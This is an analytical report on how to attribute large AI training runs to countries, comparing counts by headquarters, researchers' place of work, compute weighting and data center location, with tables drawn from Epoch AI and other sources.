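Among the 108 largest models in *Compute-intensive models*, the EU has three, all from the French company Mistral AI. The United Kingdom has one of its own and seven shared with other countries. Europe's total is therefore 3 without the United Kingdom, 4 with the United Kingdom's own model, and 11 if the shared models also count.

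None of these figures includes models that American companies made in European offices but that are not tagged as European. The clearest case is the first LLaMA, a language model Meta released in February 2023. Researchers at Meta's Paris laboratory did much of the work, but the paper gives their affiliation as "Meta AI", with no city, so even a careful count by affiliation would treat the model as American.

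Two of the authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta that year and helped to found Mistral AI, also in Paris. Lample co-authored Mistral Large 2, which *Compute-intensive models* tags as French. His work on large language models was attributed to a different country after he changed employers, although he stayed in the same city.

Epoch tags multinational developers inconsistently. Microsoft Research has a British tag as well as an American one, presumably because of its laboratory in Cambridge, but Meta AI has only an American tag despite its laboratory in Paris. If Meta AI also had a French tag, France's total under full counting would rise from 3 of the 108 largest models to 13, more than the United Kingdom's 8.

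Thirteen would be too high as a measure of French work, because Meta's American teams had a large part in the later Llama models. The British total has the same problem, because the database takes a model's country from the organisation's record. Phi-4 is therefore tagged as British whether or not anyone in the United Kingdom worked on it. A comparison of the two countries should treat the foreign offices of American companies the same way in both. At present it doesn't, so France probably looks weaker than it should next to the United Kingdom.

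### Headquarters or place of work?

The main argument for using headquarters is control. Senior managers at the head office usually decide which models to train, how much to spend and whether to release the result. Most of the profit also goes to the company and its owners, wherever the researchers live. A government that wants to impose a duty on a developer needs to know which company is responsible, although some laws go by the company's ultimate parent.

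Headquarters are also easy to find, since a company has one head office and outsiders can usually look it up. It is much harder to establish where the researchers worked. In *Compute-intensive models*, the author field for Gemini 1.0 Ultra contains only "Gemini Team", and the field for Grok-3 is empty. Even a full list of names would often be of little use without the office where each person worked.

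The argument for counting by place of work is that it shows where people have the skills to train large models. People who have trained one know things that are hard to learn from papers, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together and what to do when a run becomes unstable. They take this knowledge with them when they move to another company or start their own. For example, a count by headquarters in early 2023 would have shown very little French activity, just before former Meta researchers in Paris set up Mistral AI, one of Europe's leading AI developers.

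Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness of its rule, but the size of the error varies by country. American companies have large research offices in London, Paris and Zurich, so a count by headquarters attributes a lot of European work to the United States. It also leaves out American researchers at foreign companies, but there are probably far fewer of them.

Counting models by where their developers work does not show who can stop a project or sell the model. If Google closed DeepMind's London office, the British government could do little to keep the models built there, however many of their developers were in the United Kingdom. A count by place of work would therefore make the United Kingdom look more independent than it is.

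The AI Index credits a country with a whole model if just one author works there, even if a hundred others work elsewhere. Requiring a minimum share of authors would prevent this. Epoch AI already labels a model as a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30 percent of the authors come from each. Applying the same threshold to countries would exclude very small contributions, but it would work only for models with a detailed list of authors.

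Assigning a model to the country where its developer is headquartered works better for questions about power, responsibility and money, and for any ranking that has to include models without named authors. Where the developer's staff work is a better guide to where expertise exists, but the public data can't yet support a full ranking by place of work. The published affiliation counts are closer to counts of organisations, and they include a few foreign offices but leave out others.

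### Hong Kong and companies that move

Stanford HAI and Our World in Data list Hong Kong separately from China. Epoch AI's comparison of compute growth used headquarters "inside the People's Republic of China" as its criterion. Taken literally, that would include Hong Kong, which is a special administrative region of China.

Adding Hong Kong's one notable model of 2025 to the Chinese count would raise that count only slightly, from 30 to at most 31.

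SenseChat has both China and Hong Kong tags because its developer, SenseTime, was founded in Hong Kong and does much of its business on the mainland. If Hong Kong counts as part of China, SenseChat is Chinese. If Hong Kong counts as a separate place, a strict multinational category would remove SenseChat from both totals.

Universities cause the same problem. Stanford HAI lists the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Shenzhen Research Institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong among the organisations with a notable model in 2025. The institute belongs to a Hong Kong university but is in mainland China. Hong Kong's total for the year is only one model, so either the two organisations worked on the same model or the AI Index placed the institute in China.

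A company may be registered far from where its staff work. The holding companies of Alibaba and ByteDance are both registered in the Cayman Islands, although their main offices are in China. Counting by place of registration would move Alibaba's 11 notable models of 2025 from China's total of 30 to the Cayman Islands. A headquarters rule should therefore use the main office rather than the place of registration.

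Headquarters can move too. Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It built its product on other companies' models, so the move did not change which country any large training run was attributed to. If a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot did the same, its next model would count as Singaporean under the headquarters rule, even if most of the engineers stayed in China. Place of work would be a better guide in that case, at least until the staff moved as well.

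The move could also change how the company's earlier models are counted. In *Compute-intensive models*, the country column is headed "Country (from Organization)", so each model's tag comes from the company's record. If Epoch changed the country in that record, the tags on all the company's earlier models would change too, and China would lose models that Chinese teams had trained years before. Epoch avoided this with DeepMind by keeping the old DeepMind and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, which is why Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, still has only a British tag. Epoch would need to do the same for any developer that moved.

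## Do the shares change when runs are weighted by compute?

Weighting by compute reverses the order of the top two countries. China has 37 percent of the entries in Epoch AI's table of large-scale models and the United States has 33 percent, but most of those models are far smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, of which 26 are American, if Google's models count as American, and 4 are Chinese. Among the 25 models with compute estimates, American developers account for about 90 percent of the compute and Chinese developers for about 7 percent.

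### What a count leaves out

Suppose developers in country A do ten training runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, and a developer in country B does one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as each run in country A.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Count above 10^23 FLOP | 10 (91%) | 1 (9%) |
| Count above 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |
| Sum of compute | 2 × 10^24 (1%) | 2 × 10^26 (99%) |

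Raising the threshold removes the small runs, but every run above the new line still counts the same. At 10^25 FLOP, Grok-3 adds as much to the American total as Inflection-2, a model from the American company Inflection AI that took about 1/46 of the compute. A sum takes the full difference into account:

compute share of a country = total training compute of its models / total training compute of all models

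A disadvantage of summing compute is that a few models largely determine the total. Epoch AI found that training compute has had a heavy-tailed distribution since 2010, with a small number of models at the frontier and many much smaller ones. A country with one enormous run can therefore have a larger share than a country with fifty moderate ones. This is reasonable for showing where developers put the most resources into a single model, but misleading for showing how many developers know how to train a large model, which a count measures better.

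Summing compute also gives most of the weight to recent models. If total training compute grew fivefold a year, like the compute of frontier language models, the latest year would account for 80 percent of all compute ever used (1 / (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 0.8). In the list of 33, seven models from the first half of 2025 account for 66 percent of the estimated compute.

Even a complete total of training-run compute would cover only part of the compute used to develop AI. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at two Chinese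 companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI).

### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

The list includes Epoch's compute estimates for the models that have them, but it doesn't include countries. The table below assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, and shows Google separately because Google DeepMind is based in London.

| Developers | Models | Share of models | Models with an estimate | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Share of compute |
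|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, except Google | 20 | 61% | 16 | 104.9 | 84% |
| Google | 6 | 18% | 2 | 6.6 | 5% |
| China | 4 | 12% | 4 | 8.4 | 7% |
| France | 2 | 6% | 2 | 3.2 | 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 3% | 1 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Total | 33 | 100% | 25 | 124.2 | 100% |

The Chinese models are Doubao-pro from ByteDance, GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu AI, and Pangu Ultra from Huawei. Both French models are from Mistral AI, and the Saudi one is from the oil company Aramco. (Dividing Google's compute equally between the United States and the United Kingdom would give the latter about 3 percent, roughly the same as France.)

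Eight of the 33 models have no compute estimate, so the two columns of shares cover different sets of models. A fairer comparison calculates both sets of shares from the 25 models that have estimates. By count, China has 16 percent of these models, and the United States without Google has 64 percent. Weighting by compute cuts China's share by more than half and raises the US share, still without Google, by 20 percentage points.

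Much of that difference comes from one model. Grok-3 accounts for 37 percent of the compute in the table and used more than five times as much as the four Chinese models together. Without it, the American share excluding Google would be 75 percent and the Chinese share 11 percent. The United States would still be far ahead, but the exact percentages depend on Grok-3.

A higher threshold would remove China from the ranking. In its forecasts, Epoch counts a model as close to the largest run if it used more than 10 percent of that run's compute. In mid-2025 that meant more than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six models on the list exceeded it: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is from Google, and the other five are from other American companies. The largest Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, used about 8 percent as much compute as Grok-3.

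Llama 4 Behemoth, one of those six, may not belong on the list because Meta was still training it when Epoch made its estimate. Removing it would lower the American share by less than one percentage point.

### How Epoch estimates the compute

When a developer publishes its training compute, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This method needs only the model's size and the amount of training data, which developers of downloadable models often publish.

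The formula can go badly wrong for models that use only part of their network at a time. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

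Mistakenly using all 1 trillion of Kimi K2's parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then appear larger than all four Chinese models on the list combined, although it is well below the list's threshold.

If the number of parameters or tokens is unknown, Epoch can work from the hardware instead, as in its second estimate for Llama 2-70B. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip time. Epoch assumed a maximum speed of 125 trillion operations per second, of which OpenAI achieved 30 percent:

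2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of their hardware's peak performance. At 50 percent, the same run would have taken 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, so this assumption alone can change the result by a factor of 1.7. This is the main reason Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. Its figure for Grok-3 also comes from training time and hardware, and from public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk.

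Sometimes a run's compute can only be estimated from its cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

Epoch's last resort is to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median of the estimates. This doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get higher scores partly by doing more computation when they answer.

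The main weakness of the benchmark method is that developers differ in how good a model they can make with a given amount of compute. An efficient developer's model scores high for its compute, so the curve overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To test the method, it left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others.

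| Model left out | Developer's country | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate / known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | China | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | United States | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Epoch also ran a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family. The estimates for the family's three models were 0.5, 3.2 and 1.2 times the known values. Across all the tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0.

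The benchmark method overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models, and would have put Qwen-2.5 72B above 10^25 FLOP when it was actually below. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but if Chinese developers get better results from limited compute, as one would expect when chips are scarce, benchmark estimates will tend to overstate China's compute.

Summing compute across models can also count the same training more than once, because Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in the total for every model built on it. Epoch gives 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4.0 × 10^24 each for R1 and its May 2025 update, and 3.6 × 10^24 for V3.1, which add up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 only once, so the real total is less than 5 × 10^24. The list of 33 mostly avoids this problem because Epoch left out variants of the same model, but anyone who sums the whole database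 has to remove the overlap first.

### How far can an estimation error move a country's share?

GLM-4-Plus is the best example, because it accounts for 43 percent of the Chinese compute on the list and Epoch apparently estimated it from benchmark scores. The listed value is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true value is smaller by the average factor of 2.2, the Chinese total falls from 8.4 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the total for all countries falls from 124.2 × 10^25 to 122.2 × 10^25, which makes China's share about 5 percent. If the true value is larger by the same factor, the totals are 12.7 × 10^25 and 128.5 × 10^25, and China's share is about 10 percent.

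The estimates for six other models on the list rest mainly on benchmarks: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These estimates could all be too high, all be too low, or err in different directions.

| Assumption | United States, except Google | Google | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates as listed | 84% | 5% | 7% |
| GLM-4-Plus really 2.2 times smaller | 86% | 5% | 5% |
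| GLM-4-Plus really 2.2 times larger | 82% | 5% | 10% |
| All seven really 2.2 times smaller | 85% | 5% | 6% |
| All seven really 2.2 times larger | 83% | 6% | 8% |
| Chinese model 2.2 times smaller, the other six 2.2 times larger | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Chinese model 2.2 times larger, the other six 2.2 times smaller | 81% | 5% | 11% |

An error that affects all countries alike largely cancels out. The shares change most when the method is wrong in opposite directions for Chinese and American models. Even then, China's share is between 4 and 11 percent. Its total would have to be more than twelve times larger to equal the American total without Google, so such errors can't change the ranking.

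Errors in compute estimates change a country's count only when they move a model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the models close to it are mostly from countries with few models. Of the seven models from outside the United States and Google, four are within 20 percent of the threshold: GLM-4, Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large and Aramco's model. If Epoch's estimates for these four were 25 percent too high, China's count would fall from 4 to 2, France's from 2 to 1 and Saudi Arabia's from 1 to 0. The same errors would barely affect the shares of compute.

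The count may also omit some models. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 were above the threshold, including Kling and Seedance, two Chinese video generators. If all 22 were above it and Chinese, which is very unlikely, China would have 26 models, the same as the United States with Google's models included. The American lead by count is therefore fairly safe for mid-2025, although its size is uncertain.

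### Models with no estimate

The eight models without a compute figure are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch listed them because of how well they perform and how much hardware the two companies have. For example, it included the video generators Sora and Veo 2 because users preferred them to Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

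Each of the eight adds one to a count but nothing to a sum. The sum therefore treats them as if OpenAI and Google had trained them with no compute at all, which is the one value that is certainly wrong. Two other assumptions give a more realistic range:

| Compute of each of the eight models | United States, except Google | Google | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 84% | 5% | 7% |
| 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold | 82% | 8% | 6% |
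| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as for GPT-4.5 | 74% | 18% | 5% |

Google's share changes the most, more than tripling in the last row. Its 5 percent share in the original table is low mostly because Epoch has estimates for only two of Google's six models. China's share falls slightly in both cases. The combined share of the United States and Google rises from 90 percent to as much as 93 percent.

The gaps are much larger in the database as a whole. Epoch AI has a country for 3,640 of its 3,731 models, or 98 percent, but training compute for only 1,429, or 38 percent. A sum of compute by country therefore leaves out more than three fifths of the models. Coverage is better among notable models, but far from complete. For 2023, Epoch had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable models that were not just further training of another model.

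Readers can easily miss these gaps. Epoch AI explains that its interactive charts show only models with an estimate of the plotted quantity, such as compute or parameters, so a chart of training compute by country looks complete even if several of the largest models are absent.

### Which countries do the gaps favour?

Stanford HAI's latest AI Index found that American models used more compute than Chinese ones, but it warned that the comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not reported their training compute. Stanford HAI is right that evidence is missing, but the unreported American runs are probably larger than the known Chinese ones, so including them would most likely widen the gap.

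The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the companies' overall resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the gap was even wider for OpenAI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American laboratories' compute advantage at 10 to 100 times.

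Spending is a rough guide to the size of training runs, because it also covers experiments and running models for users. A company that learns from others' results needs fewer experiments and can put more of its compute into final runs. Suppose Anthropic put 10 percent of its compute into final runs and the two Chinese companies put in 30 percent. A tenfold difference in spending would then mean only about a threefold difference in the compute used for final runs. The American runs would still be larger in total, and the bias would reverse only if the gap between those percentages were much wider.

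Two other gaps are harder to judge. Some models are never announced, and Epoch may overlook others that their developers describe only in Chinese. The three gaps affect the three kinds of share differently:

| Gap in the data | Count above 10^23 FLOP | Count above 10^25 FLOP | Sum of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratories don't publish compute | Understates the United States | Small effect | Understates the United States, probably by a lot in recent data |
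| Models are never announced | Direction unclear | Probably a small effect | Direction unclear, but one huge run could matter |
| Chinese-language sources are harder to search | Understates China | Slightly understates China | Very small effect |

Non-disclosure has little effect on the count above 10^25 FLOP because Epoch accepts other evidence for models of that size. But the table of models above 10^23 FLOP leaves out any model without an estimate, however large the model.

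Epoch thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become publicly known, while smaller ones may go unannounced. If so, missing models would affect compute totals and counts above a high threshold less than counts above a low one. The argument is weaker if a company keeps its largest model for internal use. Models are also announced some time after they are trained, so even a complete list of announced models would be somewhat out of date.

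Epoch AI has made a particular effort to find Chinese models but acknowledges that its coverage of them may still be worse than its coverage of other models. Its weekly Google search for new models may miss some of the kind that Rahman and colleagues found on Baidu.

For the list of 33, Epoch also checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, CompassRank and CompassArena. It examined every model that scored above those known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch would have missed a Chinese model above 10^25 FLOP only if the model performed poorly or was not on the leaderboards. But Epoch reviewed every recent release only for companies known to have enough hardware. These were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and one Chinese company, ByteDance.

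Missing a Chinese model affects China's share of compute much less than its share of models. Adding a Chinese model of 10^25 FLOP to the list would raise China's share of models from 12 to 15 percent, but its share of compute only from 6.8 to 7.5 percent. A missed model of 10^23 FLOP would also change the count by one, but would have no visible effect on total compute.

At the lower threshold, missing Chinese models make China's share too low, and missing compute figures make the American share too low. It isn't clear which error is larger. When compute is summed, nearly all the likely bias understates the American share.

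### What has changed since mid-2025?

The list of 33 is now well out of date, given the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Epoch seems not to have updated the list, but some of its newer tables include revised estimates and later models.

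Epoch has lowered its figure for Grok-3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and made smaller reductions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It no longer gives estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which together made up 16 percent of the compute on the original list. The newer tables also include three later models above 10^25 FLOP: xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25).

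| Developers | Original list | Same list with later estimates | With the three later models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, except Google | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Google | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| China | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| France | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1% | 1% | 1% |

China's share rises from 7 to 9 percent in the middle column because Epoch lowered or withdrew estimates for American models. Most of the changes in that column are unrelated to what Chinese developers did. In the last column, Grok-3 and Grok 4 account for 57 percent of all the compute. If xAI built Grok 4 on the same base model as Grok-3, which seems likely, that column counts some of the same operations twice. Without Grok-3, the United States excluding Google would have 82 percent and China 9 percent.

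Newer Chinese models are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. With exactly 32 trillion, the rule of six gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would need just over 34 trillion to pass the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would pass at 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 was already trained on 15.5 trillion, and developers usually give a larger model more data, so K3 is probably above the threshold. These two models could raise China's count by two, but they would add very little to its share of total compute, because that total includes Grok 4.

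Adding them would also make the sum less balanced, because the American models of 2026 are mostly missing from it. Epoch AI has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does have figures for three Chinese models from December 2025 and January 2026: Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24). A sum over these six models would give China 100 percent of the compute. (Some recent Chinese entries are blank too, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, although anyone can download both models.)

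The same problem probably affects the record for the largest known run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released fourteen months earlier. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Developers may have fallen short of that trend, but more likely some used more compute than Grok 4 without publishing enough for Epoch to make an estimate. One run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would exceed the combined compute of all 25 models in the original table.

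This affects any current chart of compute shares. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg divides the compute of Epoch's notable models among the United States, China and the rest of the world for each year, with data up to August 2026. Poleg splits the compute of a model from several countries equally among them, and concludes that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute, which agrees with the list of 33. But the chart includes only models with a numerical estimate, so its split between the two countries is much less reliable for 2026 than for earlier years.

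Estimating each company's total compute use doesn't require details about individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) takes this approach for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). All of them are American or American-owned, so the data can't yet give a national share. Similar estimates for Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot would allow a comparison of the United States and China that doesn't depend on what each company publishes about its models.

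## What changes when runs are assigned to the country where the data center stands?

Assigning runs by data center location would very probably put the United States ahead of China in the count of large-scale models, because American data centers most likely trained many of the models that Epoch AI lists as multinational or British. Nobody can check this model by model because few developers disclose where they train. The best substitute is the location of AI chips. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Malaysia, which has no known large-scale model of its own, hosts one of the world's largest AI data centers.

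### Why no database applies the location rule

If a developer uses data centers in several countries, the natural way to divide the run under the location rule is by operations:

country's part of a run = FLOP performed in that country / total FLOP of the run

A training run that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas and 1 × 10^25 in Norway would count as 0.8 of a run for the United States and 0.2 for Norway. Unlike an equal split among the developers' countries, this division has a correct answer, because every operation takes place on a particular chip. But only the developer and its cloud provider have the records of where the operations took place.

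Some developers split runs between sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several supercomputers in different places. They expect this to become more common as single sites run short of electricity. Splitting a run doesn't affect a national ranking as long as all the sites are in one country.

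Epoch AI's database has no field for where a model was trained, and such a field would probably be mostly empty. Epoch knows the chip type for only 32 percent of the models, the number of chips for 23 percent and the training time for 15 percent, and developers have less reason to publish the data center's location than any of these.

Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest training runs known as of March 2025 to specific machines. They found a likely machine for about half of the runs and official confirmation for about a third, or roughly eight, which is too few to rank countries. Chinese runs were slightly easier to match, but outsiders can't repeat the work from the public data because *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, anonymises the Chinese systems and rounds their specifications.

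### Where are the chips?

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues gathered 825 entries from company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and web searches. To qualify, a system needed chips suited to training AI models and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system of its time, all on one campus. They removed planned systems, likely duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 470. In March 2025, the systems in the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and those in China had about 15 percent.

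The data set covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43 percent of the chips that Meta reportedly owned, 3 percent of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. The national shares are more reliable than the company shares because coverage of China is similar to coverage of the world. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with an outside estimate and found that it also represented 10 to 20 percent of capacity. They are less sure of the historical shares. In their data, China's share reached about 40 percent at the start of 2022, which may be real or may only reflect which systems they found.

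The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones in operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. They had 7.7 times the performance in H100-equivalents, which express capacity as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. H100-equivalents give more weight to chips that can also do faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the Chinese systems probably had fewer of those.

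Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Unlike a list of known machines, this method can detect chips that no company has announced.

Smuggling is the main weakness of the customs-based estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. If the customs-based estimate missed all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 15 percent than to 10 percent. The estimate would also overstate the shares of the countries that the chips passed through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from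 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of individual AI data centers, which it finds through sources such as news reports and satellite images. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported just over 60 sites on the list in July, and the list has since grown to 99. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites listed in September had about 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

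The list is good for looking up particular sites but poor for estimating China's share. Only three of those 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what outsiders can verify from open sources. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's older data on chip clusters as lower bounds for much the same reason.

Counts of all data centers are even less useful. The latest AI Index from Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, but most of these store files, run websites or handle company software. The count gives each of them the same weight as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center on Epoch's list, which has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers.

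Comparing countries by total data center power is a little better, but it still overstates China's strength. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24 gigawatts, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. For AI chips, the ratio is about 7 to 1. The paper also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

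### Why capacity is not the same as training

A data center full of AI chips may never carry out a large training run. Epoch AI notes that the sites on its list can also be used for experiments and for running finished models for users. A country's training compute over a period therefore depends on more than its chips:

training compute = chip capacity × share of time spent on training runs × efficiency × length of the period

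National shares of capacity equal national shares of training only if chips are equally efficient and spend the same fraction of their time on large training runs in every country. Suppose the United States has 75 percent of capacity, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent, with equal efficiency. If developers use 10 percent of the chips' time for large training runs in China and 5 percent everywhere else, the American share of training is 65 percent and the Chinese share is 26 percent.

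These percentages are invented, because companies don't publish the real ones, which are probably low. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and that spending doesn't include running models for users. A small difference in how countries use their chips could therefore change the shares considerably.

The type of chip matters too. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power. Pilz and colleagues point out that its fast memory still lets it serve users about as well as the H100 on some tasks. A data center with H20s is therefore much better at running models than its FLOP per second would suggest, but not at training them.

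Training one model on many chips also requires a fast network between them, and outsiders rarely know whether a site has one. Pilz and colleagues include sites regardless, because an owner can upgrade the network for about 10 to 20 percent of the whole system's cost. Including them is reasonable for measuring what a country could train, but less so for measuring what it has trained.

### Runs outside the developer's country

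Developers who name the machine or cloud region they used provide the clearest evidence of where runs take place. At least five models have a documented training location outside their main developer's country, not counting models from Chinese companies, which also use data centers abroad.

| Model | Main developers | Place of training | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | United Kingdom, Germany, United States | Eastern United States | 7 × 10^22 |
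| Jais 13B (2023) | United Arab Emirates, United States | California | 3 × 10^22 |
| OLMo 7B, AMD version (2024) | United States | Finland | 8 × 10^22 |
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | Portugal and partners | Spain | 2 × 10^23 |
| TildeOpen (2025) | Latvia | Finland | 4 × 10^23 |

Stable Diffusion is an image generator from a research group in Munich, the New York company Runway and Stability AI in London. Its model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, lists 150,000 hours of chip time on Amazon's cloud in the region "US-east". The developers included the region so that they could estimate carbon emissions, which depend on the local power grid. (The compute figure in the table assumes that the chips achieved 40 percent of their maximum speed. The other figures use the rule of six.)

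Jais is a language model for Arabic and English. The Emirati technology group G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi developed it with Cerebras, an American chip company. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, according to their 2023 paper. When Cerebras announced that machine the same year, it gave the location as Santa Clara, California. The United Arab Emirates therefore gets at least a share of Jais if runs are assigned by headquarters, but none if they are assigned by data center location.

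Assigning runs to the country where the data center stands moves one version of OLMo from the United States to Finland. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained the model on two clusters to check that its software worked equally well on Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the OLMo paper, the AMD version ran on LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland.

The two most recent cases also used European public machines. A group led from Lisbon trained EuroLLM-9B on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to its 2025 technical report. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen on LUMI, according to its documentation. Of the five cases, only these two are above 10^23 FLOP, so only they would count as large-scale models.

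Falcon-180B would be a much larger case if its location were known. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained it with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using up to 4,096 chips. The model card lists Amazon's cloud but no region. The run can therefore be attributed to the United States by cloud provider or to the United Arab Emirates by developer, but it can't be assigned to a country by data center location.

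Mistral 7B, an early model from France's Mistral AI, may have been trained on machines in two countries. In their 2023 paper, the developers thank the American cloud company CoreWeave for help with their cluster, and the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer near Bologna, Italy, for computing resources. They don't say how much of the final run used each, so dividing it between the two countries would be guesswork.

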